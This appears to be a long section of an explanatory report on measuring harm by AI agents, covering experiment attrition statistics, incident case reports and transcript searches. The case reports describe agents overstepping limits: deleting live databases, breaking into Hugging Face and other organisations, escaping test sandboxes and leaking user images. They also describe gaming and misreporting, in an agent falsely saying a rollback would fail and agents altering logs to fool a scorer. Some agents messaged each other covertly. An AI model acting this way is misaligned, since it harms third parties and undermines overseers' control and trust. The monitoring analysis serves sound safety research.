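The basic remedy is to analyse everyone in the group to which the team first assigned them, whether or not they stayed, which medical researchers call intention-to-treat analysis. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest counting absent users as zero where that makes sense, as it does for clicks, time or money spent. Where it doesn't, they use only the users they can observe and assume that missing values follow the same pattern in both groups. They consider this reasonable for most randomised experiments, but acknowledge that a change can affect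 how often people come back. Harm is likely to have that effect. Counting missing reports of harm as zero would also be wrong, because a user who left without answering a survey has not reported being unharmed.

The next step is to compare retention, the share of each group that is still active. Before showing any results, Microsoft's experiment platform runs a related check on whether the numbers of users in the two groups match the planned split. It raises an alert if a mismatch at least that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 2,000 experiments. According to Microsoft Research, about 6% of the company's experiments had a mismatch.

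This check would miss the harm in the worked example. Applied to active users, it would compare 10,000 with 9,880, and a random split of that many people would produce a gap at least as large about 39% of the time. Nearly 500 treatment users would have to leave before the alert went off. Comparing retention is far more sensitive here because it uses the known number of people assigned to each group. By chance alone, 120 of 10,000 users would practically never leave one group while none left the other.

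In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), researchers had AI agents operate 826 social accounts and tested whether platform bans and suspensions had cut short some experimental conditions more than others. They compared the number of days each account was active and found no significant difference by location, age or gender. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because two groups can lose equal numbers of very different users.

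### Bounding what is missing

When people are missing from a survey, a team can calculate the lowest and highest rates their answers could have produced. In the worked example, 80 active users report harm and 120 users are missing. If none of the missing users suffered harm, the rate is 80 out of 10,000, or 0.8%. If all of them did, it is 200 out of 10,000, or 2.0%. The true rate lies in that range, provided that the active users all answered correctly. In this example it is 2.0%, because everyone who left did so after being harmed.

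Real products also lose users for ordinary reasons, which makes the range much wider. If 5% of users in both groups would have left anyway, the treatment group has 614 missing users, and 76 of those who remain report harm. The range is then 0.8% to 6.9%. If only 30% of the active users in the original example answered the survey, the range would be about 0.2% to 71%, which is too wide to be useful.

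The team can narrow the range by contacting a random sample of the users who left and persuading nearly all of them to answer. In the version with ordinary churn, 124 of the 614 missing users suffered harm, so a sample of 100 would contain about 20 harmed users. Scaling this up to all 614 and adding the 76 harmed users who stayed gives an overall harm rate of about 2%, with a margin of error of roughly half a percentage point. An optional exit form would be less reliable, because people who fill it in may differ from those who leave without doing so.

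Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, instead address how the change affects users who would stay with either version. The control group still includes the kind of people the new version drives away, so its active users are not directly comparable with the treatment group's. The analyst therefore removes the surplus from the control group. In the original example, 100% of control users and 98.8% of treatment users stayed, so the surplus is 1.2% of the control group, or 120 people.

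Nobody knows which 120 control users to remove, so the analyst tries both extremes. Suppose that 500 control users do 48 tasks a week and the other 9,500 do 8, which still averages 10. Removing the 120 busiest users lowers the control average to 9.54, and removing the 120 least busy raises it to 10.02. The treatment group's average is 10.27, so the gain for people who would stay in either group is between 0.24 and 0.73 tasks a week.

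The method assumes monotonicity, meaning that the change affects people's decisions to stay in only one direction. If the new version drives some users away, it must not also retain anyone who would have left the old one. Removing approval prompts could easily break this assumption. It might drive away 120 people whose files the agent deletes and keep 120 others who would have left because they were tired of the prompts. Retention would then be equal in both versions, leaving no surplus to remove. The lower and upper bounds would coincide, so the result could be wrong while showing no uncertainty.

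Even when the assumption holds, Lee bounds apply only to users who would stay under both versions. They can show whether the apparent gain in tasks is real for those users, but they leave out the users the new version drove away, who may well have been harmed most. The survey range and a follow-up of users who left are more useful for estimating how many people an agent harmed.

### Whether churn reveals the harm

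Churn can reveal an agent's harm when the harm is common and makes most of its victims leave promptly. The treatment group then loses more users than the control group, and the team can see this without anyone complaining or working out what the agent did. In the version of the example with 5% ordinary churn, 500 people leave the control group and 614 leave the treatment group. That difference typically varies by about 32 by chance, so a gap of 114 would stand out.

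It is much weaker for rare harm. If the new version harmed 20 people instead of 200, about 11 extra users would leave, far too few to distinguish from chance. The team would need about 580,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Harm such as a deleted folder or a leaked key could be serious even at a much lower rate.

*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports an experiment in which a job-matching platform tried to keep job seekers from leaving by changing which ones it recommended to companies. The estimated odds of leaving were lower in the treatment group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among people who had previously received one or two approaches from companies, the odds were about 5% lower, also not a significant difference. Like the streaming study and the audit with agent-run accounts,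 this experiment did not measure whether the people who left had been harmed.

Running a test for longer may not give a more precise answer. Dmitriev notes that sessions per user, a measure of how often people return to a search engine, almost never moved in Bing's experiments, and its margin of error did not shrink over time as it did for many other measures. A null result also doesn't rule out a change that matters. In one MSN test, page views per user rose by 0.5%, which the company would consider meaningful, but the test could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more.

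Churn can also come too late for an experiment to measure. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) note in *Measuring Long-Term Treatment Effects* that some effects take months or even years to build up. A customer who has paid for a year may stay subscribed for months after deciding not to renew, and a user whose leaked key has not yet been exploited has no reason to leave.

Many people can't leave because their employer chose the agent. If only 30 of the 120 leavers in the original example had been free to go, their departures would be about what chance produces in ordinary churn. But 170 harmed people would still be active, so a complete survey of active users would find a rate of 1.7%, close to the true 2%. Surveys of active users therefore work best when harmed users can't leave, and churn works best when they can. A team with both kinds of customer needs both measures and should analyse the two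 groups separately.

An A/B test can mislead when a change drives some users away while keeping others. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a test shows better recommendations and lower churn, although the change will eventually shrink the product's user base. The test in the model has an unlimited number of users, so the error isn't due to chance.

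In the model, equal numbers of two kinds of user arrive in each period. One kind gets good recommendations (quality 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the other gets poor ones (0.25). Within each kind, users also differ in their underlying tendency to stay (0.75 or 0.25), for reasons the system can't observe. The chance that a user leaves in a given period is (1 − q) × (1 − e), where q is recommendation quality and e is the tendency to stay. Because well-served users stay longer, they make up three-quarters of the user base once arrivals and departures balance.

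A developer then raises quality for the badly served users from 0.25 to about 0.44, and lowers it for the well-served ones from 0.75 to about 0.70. Working through Ma's formulas gives the following:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Churn per period, well-served users | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| Churn per period, badly served users | 28.1% | 21.1% |
| Churn per period, all users, in the test | 14.1% | 13.6% |
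| Eventual number of users (arrivals per period = 1) | 7.11 | 6.86 |

The badly served users benefit a lot, and the benefit shows quickly because so many of them used to leave. The well-served users lose a little each period, but they would have stayed for a long time, so the losses keep accumulating. The total number of users rises at first and doesn't fall below its old level until the seventh period. If a period is a month, a six-month test could still show a larger user base.

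An agent could produce this pattern if greater autonomy impressed newcomers but occasionally damaged the work of long-standing customers. Ma's model is deliberately simple and doesn't use data from a real product, so it shows that overall churn can mislead, but not how often it does. Dividing users into segments by how likely they are to leave, as Ma suggests, is a partial remedy. In this example, it would make the rise from 9.4% to 11.1% visible in the first period. The team would still need to have chosen the right segments, because if the agent harmed some users and helped others in the same segment, extra departures among the first group could be offset by fewer among the second.

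## Case reports: deleted databases, a disputed outage and an intrusion

Experiments can show that one version of an agent does more harm than another without explaining any single case. Case reports describe one event in detail, usually in the words of the people involved. They can prove that a kind of harm happens and show how somebody connected it to an agent. But they exist only for harm that somebody noticed, and the people who write them often have a product or reputation to protect.

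### Deletions that the owners noticed at once

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing what they want. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system.

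When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without permission. It also wrote that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data himself. He thought the agent had either made up its answer about the rollback or not known what recovery options existed.

If Lemkin had believed the agent's claim, he might have given up on data he could still recover. He told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim next time. Anyone who recorded the case from the agent's messages would also have overstated the loss. Controlled tests, rather than a single case like his, are needed to measure how often agents misreport what they have done.

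Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged on X that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. He said Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

A deletion in April 2026 did more damage to outsiders. PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted its live database on a Friday afternoon. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that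 hosted PocketOS's data. The volume, which was deleted in nine seconds, turned out to hold the live database and its backups.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. He restored the newest backup he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

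More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it on Sunday, within 30 minutes of Cooper and Crane making contact, according to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). According to Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), the company keeps separate off-site backups in case of disasters, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway says that PocketOS got all its data back.

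The size of the loss therefore depends on when someone measured it. On Saturday it was three months of bookings and customer records, but by Sunday evening it was a weekend of disruption and any remaining cleanup. Before Railway recovered the data, Crane wrote that he expected one problem to take weeks: some newer customers were still being billed through the payment company Stripe, although their accounts were missing from the restored database. The recovery may have shortened that work. But a wrong charge that surfaced in June would have looked like an ordinary accounting mistake, and a renter whose booking had vanished would have had good reason to blame the rental firm.

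*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar case involving Claude Code. Software engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website when he realised the agent was destroying the live version, including a database with years of course data. A set-up mistake on his new laptop had left the software unable to tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. He got the data back with help from Amazon Web Services, which hosted it. Grigorev said he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

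These cases were easy to trace for similar reasons. Each owner was using the agent or checked the system soon afterwards. The agent had just been making changes, so it was an obvious possible cause. The effect was also sudden and very large, and a company soon notices that its database is missing. By contrast, the office manager's folder of old contracts might go unopened for months, and any colleague could have deleted it from the shared drive.

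Railway's own records would not have revealed the harm to PocketOS. Abdelwahab writes that the request carried a valid access token, so the API handled it like a command from a person or an automated script. Without Crane's complaint, Railway would have seen a customer deleting its own data.

The sequence of events was clear, but the people involved blamed different things. Crane blamed Cursor's safeguards and Railway's system, which let a token created for managing web domains delete a live database. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions. Crane also wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, while Abdelwahab describes narrower kinds that were available but concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and Railway has since added the same delay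 to deletions made through its API.

### An outage with two explanations

The cause of an incident is harder to establish when only the affected company has detailed records. In early 2026, the *Financial Times* linked a December 2025 AWS outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon published a rebuttal, and the technology site GeekWire describes both accounts.

Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that an AWS system was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro make changes. The agent had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". Several employees said AI tools had also contributed to another recent disruption. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

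Amazon blamed the December outage on user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions). It said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it.

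These accounts differ mainly about which event to call the cause. The permissions explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why anyone or anything would choose to. If the newspaper's sources are right, the outage required both the excessive permissions and the agent's decision to delete the environment.

Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, but that doesn't show a person would have been as likely to make it. To find out, the company would have to compare agents' changes with similar changes made by people with equally broad access. Neither account includes such a comparison.

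The disagreement may come partly from the purpose of outage reviews. Engineers use them to find something they can fix, and permissions are easier to fix than an agent's judgment. Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems, which should help prevent careless actions by both people and agents. But to measure how much harm agents cause, a team needs to record when an agent took the action, whoever was at fault. If Amazon's records list only "user error", they will help engineers prevent a repeat but will be of little use for counting incidents that involved agents.

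The lack of customer inquiries is weak evidence that the outage did little damage, because someone who finds a spending report unavailable can easily come back the next day without complaining.

AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Outsiders must weigh the accounts of anonymous employees, whose motives they can't check, against the account of AWS, which sells AI agents.

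The number of outages is disputed as well. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, repeated the claim that Amazon's cloud unit, AWS, had at least two outages involving its AI tools. Amazon said the claim that a second event affected AWS was "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. A researcher cataloguing these reports could reasonably record two outages caused by AI at AWS, or one at AWS and one in another part of Amazon, or none.

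Another dispute followed in March 2026, over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Nolan reports that CNBC and the *Financial Times* had seen internal documents that originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, somebody deleted that reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss the outages. Outsiders cannot tell whether the deletion removed an embarrassing finding or corrected a mistake.

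Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as unrelated to AI, on the grounds that its systems had let an engineering error affect more than it should have. No agent acted here, so this isn't agent harm in the strict sense. But the OECD's definition of an AI incident includes harm that the use of an AI system indirectly leads to, and bad advice that leads to an outage could well qualify. A company that classifies such cases as user error will report few AI incidents, even if its staff often act on bad advice from AI.

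### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents to test its models, mainly an unreleased research model, on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. As both model vendor and operator, OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and its own system logs, far more records than most operators have available to search. OpenAI still took nine days from the start of the intrusion to connect it to its own agents.

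OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) together give the following sequence:

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent system and says it doesn't know which model was involved |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
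| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 20 | The two companies find the same credentials and the same outside account in their investigations |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. It used language models to sort through security signals, and a combination of those signals revealed the intrusion. It then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The company could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not who was running it. It suggested that the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or a model that anyone can download. Both suggestions were wrong, as the agents came from a developer's internal test.

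OpenAI suspected little when it made its enquiry on 17 July. Its staff knew that somebody had attacked Hugging Face and worried that their own company might be among the victims.

The alert two days later was about agents interfering with OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to the technical report, that activity played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and at first nothing suggested a connection. OpenAI found the link only because its agents misbehaved again, in a place the company was monitoring. If they had stopped on 13 July, this alert would not have occurred, though Hugging Face might still have solved the case from its side, because its investigation also turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

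While following up the alert, OpenAI's responders preserved files from an account that the agents had used on an outside storage service. The files included Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the storage account. Credentials are unique, so two companies that find the same stolen ones are probably investigating the same intruder.

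Neither company could have made this match alone, because Hugging Face knew which credentials the intruder had taken and OpenAI knew where its agents had stored some. Chocron and colleagues expected that investigators could trace an agent by combining evidence from several organisations if the harm was serious enough. This case supports that expectation, but both companies had security teams that were investigating within days of the intrusion and were willing to share their findings. A small business with a few corrupted files would have had much less evidence and expertise to draw on.

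Some affected parties had almost no chance of noticing. OpenAI (2026) reported in a 28 July update to its first disclosure that the agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. In two of the accounts they had only read information, which left no damage for the owners to find. These cases came to light because OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity. Companies later did this more widely by searching stored transcripts.

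### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble before July. In late May, an internal team observed an agent leaving messages for other agents in a shared software store that OpenAI had provided for installing packages. The team also saw cases of internet access that the rules did not allow.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents made the store unavailable. After an alert the next day, responders discovered that somebody or something had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the compromise of Hugging Face's systems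 began.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response did not understand that the message board existed or why it mattered. Staff had already noticed the behaviour and linked it to the agents, but what the company learned from the May observation and the June investigation had not reached the people who decided how to respond in July. This is the same kind of reporting failure as when a colleague replaces a missing folder and tells nobody.

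These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they probably did at the time. The agents were taking a hacking test, so the staff on call in June may have expected some odd network activity. To judge how serious the mistake was, an outsider would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* is harsher, describing warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

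The independent review does little to settle this. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to examine only the events of 7–13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The two organisations received about 1,300 transcripts and identified roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack. Their review did not cover the warnings in May and June or the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents' work. The public account of both comes mainly from what OpenAI has chosen to publish.

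METR and Redwood also found that the agents had worked on altering logs of their own actions. They did this to get an automated scorer to accept their answers as honest, not to mislead later investigators. Still, anyone using transcripts as evidence has to check that the agent could not have changed them.

OpenAI's first disclosure needed corrections and additions. On 21 July, the company wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is consistent with the alert on 19 July, but readers could easily have concluded that OpenAI discovered the intrusion before hearing of it from anyone else. The company also said that the models had been looking for test solutions. METR and Redwood later found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. A case study written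 in July would have got the agents' motive wrong, and possibly also how OpenAI discovered the intrusion.

### Why public incident collections give no rate

Several organisations collect cases like these. The AI Incident Database groups published reports by event, the OECD's monitor draws on news articles, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has counted cases that people described in public posts. Each can include a case only after someone has noticed the harm, blamed an AI system and published something about it.

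Publicity depends heavily on who was harmed. Lemkin and Crane both run companies and could reach a large audience. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, according to Leib. Other Railway customers have reported similar losses on the company's support forum and received far less attention. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo wrote that an AI agent had deleted a disk with about 400 MB of backups after being asked to look into a connection error. Nobody replied publicly, and the customer marked the thread as solved without saying whether the data was recovered.

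Searching forums and social media would find more of these cases, but it would also pick up false blame. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto accused Railway's agent of erasing a live database in May 2026. Railway's support bot replied that the customer's screenshots showed the changes as "Discarded", so the deletion had never taken effect. If the bot was right, a count based on the original post would include a loss that didn't happen. The bot could also have misread the screenshots, and the thread alone isn't enough to tell.

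Details in incident collections and news articles may be out of date or wrong. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still refers to "significant data loss", although Railway reports a full recovery. The AI Incident Database entry, which is based on three reports, does mention that Railway helped recover the data. Leib's news article describes Cursor as Railway's product, although the two are separate companies. Anyone using that article to count incidents by vendor would assign this one to the wrong firm.

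Dates can be just as unreliable. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* uses 11 July, which its editors inferred from Hugging Face's description of a weekend intrusion. Measuring the detection delay from the OECD's date would give zero days instead of nine or ten.

New facts also keep emerging, and the AI Incident Database's entry on the intrusion would lack two of them if nobody had updated it after July. Its notes mention a technical reconstruction that researchers at Parse, a start-up, published on 25 September, more than ten weeks after the intrusion. They found that the agents had created nearly a million shortened web links. The entry also includes a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had raised security concerns with top executives months earlier,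 and that the executives ignored them.

One prominent case can also bring others to light. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during testing. A chart of incidents by publication date would show this as a sudden rise, but some of the rise may reflect companies looking harder or being more willing to publish what they found.

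A count of published cases therefore can't show how common the harm is, or even whether it is becoming more common. Suppose agents carry out 1 million database tasks in one year and wrongly delete 1,000 databases, of which 10 make the news. The next year they carry out 4 million tasks and wrongly delete 2,000 databases, and 30 cases make the news because journalists have become more interested in the subject. The published count has tripled and the number of deletions has doubled, while the risk per task has halved. These numbers are invented, but the public collections contain only published cases, not the total number of deletions or tasks.

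Access to companies' private records helps with part of this problem. For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR obtained non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about the agents they use internally. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. In some, agents made up results or tried to hide what they had done, which outsiders would seldom be able to notice. But the 44 incidents are only the known cases. Calculating a rate would require the number of agent runs checked and an estimate of how many incidents the checks missed.

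## Searches of stored transcripts

A company that keeps its agents' transcripts can search them for harm that nobody has reported and that public incident collections therefore miss. After the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, several AI developers ran very large searches of this kind and found break-ins that were months old. At least two of the victims had not noticed. But the companies mostly searched records of their own tests and training, so the results are weak evidence of how often customers' agents do harm.

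### Anthropic's searches

Anthropic began reviewing its stored transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the intrusion. The review, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Within a day, the company had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems.

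The models were doing hacking exercises against fictional targets. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the connection open.

One fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

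Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had detected the activity. The registry's security system had removed the malicious package after about an hour, but removing malware doesn't reveal that an AI agent uploaded it. After its review, Anthropic told the registry's staff about the incident.

The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator-level access to an outside organisation's system. It collected more credentials, changed account settings and read one person's personal information, stopping only when it ran out of its computing budget.

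The January transcript was missed because it was not among those searched. Anthropic had an AI agent do the search so that it could disclose the incidents quickly, and the agent overlooked a batch of runs that also had internet access. The company found the batch in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which was to investigate the incidents.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from tests unrelated to hacking and from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". The transcripts could still contain less serious harm.

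Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR has eight weeks to investigate, with an option to extend. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. METR and Redwood's review at OpenAI was narrower, covering one week of activity. An investigator who sees only the transcripts a company has selected can't check for a mistake like the one that hid the January incident.

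Readers may still see little of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in a separate inquiry, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the redactions, but outsiders could not check much of its reasoning.

### How a two-stage search works

Reading 481 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 4,000 years of full-time work. Companies therefore run a quick check on every transcript and carefully read only the ones it flags.

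Anthropic's first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9% of the total, which a Claude model then reviewed for harmful behaviour. Even at one minute each, a person would have needed 77 years to review the flagged transcripts, and the runs in the known incidents had lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

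A harmful run can drop out at any point:

share found = P(included) × P(flagged | included) × P(recognised | flagged)

Suppose that 100 runs did harm and the search includes 90 of them. If the first stage flags 90% of those and the reviewing model recognises 80% of what it then reads, the company finds about 65. If the reviewing model also raises a false alarm on one harmless transcript in a thousand, staff must pick out those 65 from more than 9,000 cases. They could make the reviewing model stricter about what it reports, but it would then miss more real harm. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

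The first-stage check also limits what the company can find. Looking for signs of internet access makes sense when the concern is agents escaping from a sealed test, but it could miss an agent that deleted a colleague's files on an internal network, because that deletion need not involve a public address.

A company can estimate how much a search misses by testing it on cases it already knows about. Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a one in 16 chance of finding all four. The four were also very similar, as all came from hacking exercises built by the same partner and left open to the internet by mistake. This makes them a poor test of whether the search would find a different kind of incident, such as an unauthorised purchase.

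Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would help only if harm were fairly common. If staff read 3,000 of them and found no harm, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, or about 470,000 harmful runs among the rest. Planting realistic transcripts of many kinds of harm would be a more efficient test, but it would cover only the kinds someone had thought of.

### OpenAI's review

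OpenAI's review has been slower, and the company was still finding new cases by autumn. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI was analysing roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. A person briefed on the review estimated that OpenAI had found about two dozen incidents by mid-September, according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. OpenAI expected the work to take months.

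OpenAI's public disclosure page listed 19 incidents by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The majority went back to May and June, and OpenAI took months to find them or make them public. All four of the newest entries were from June, and OpenAI had learned of three of them only in August or September.

In one of the four, an agent got past access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent that needed to make a payment to complete its task found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and used it without permission. In a third, an agent looking up public data went on to change live systems. Forlini writes that OpenAI rated the hospital data and live systems cases critical.

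OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that OpenAI sent notices where its models may have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or harmed a site. The number therefore doesn't measure how many organisations suffered serious harm. OpenAI's agents had used publicly available developer keys to read data from the US Census Bureau, but OpenAI found no improper access to Census accounts. The review was unfinished, so the number of notices could still grow.

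Some of the harm was to OpenAI's own users. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites, behind links that were not publicly listed. The images came from people who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their data. In late September, OpenAI was still trying to get some of the images taken down.

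According to Constantin, OpenAI removes account details from such data before training, and told the public that it could not link the images back to accounts. This measure, meant to protect users' privacy, leaves the company with no obvious way to tell the people affected, even though it knows what its agents did.

Outside researchers uncovered one episode before OpenAI made it public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that a team led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The site's own records were enough to show what had happened, as the researchers could reconstruct deleted pages from its edit history. They published their report on 4 September.

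OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) largely as a research question, to cover in research publications. A company can therefore know about a harm and describe it where people who count incidents are unlikely to look.

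On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for staff to report safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The company also said it would lean towards disclosing cases even when it was unsure of their significance. That change in policy may explain some of the later growth in its list.

### Google, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute

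The Jerusalem Post reported that Google and Meta also said they had found similar behaviour after the Hugging Face intrusion prompted them to look. In an internal test, Meta had told a model to hack a fictitious company, and the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Much the same thing happened with Claude Opus 4.7, so Meta's and Anthropic's tests shared a weakness.

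The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports that an Anthropic model that the British government's AI Security Institute was testing created online profiles and used them to press a software developer to approve malicious code. The developer refused. A search for completed break-ins would miss an attempt like this, although it took up a real person's time and could have caused harm.

### How long discovery took

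The companies have published enough dates to estimate some of the delays. Where they gave only a month, the table shows the shortest and longest possible delays.

| Incident (2026) | Event | Discovery | Notice or disclosure | Event to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April | 24 July | 27 July or later | 12–16 weeks |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Before Anthropic's second report | 6–8 months |
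| OpenAI, Australian health data portal | June | August | 10 September | 1–3 months |
| OpenAI, cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Public disclosure in October | 2–3 months |

OpenAI declined to say when its agents had posted the 53 images, so nobody outside the company can work out that delay.

Notifying those affected could take weeks more. Anthropic began contacting the first three organisations three days after finding the incidents. OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to notify Australia, and did so by emailing a general government inbox. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told OpenAI's chief executive that this was unacceptable. Albanese announced the break-in himself on 23 September.

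The hospital bed data may have come from the same Australian portal, but OpenAI did not immediately tell Forlini which government's website was involved. Anyone listing incidents from news reports could easily count one break-in twice.

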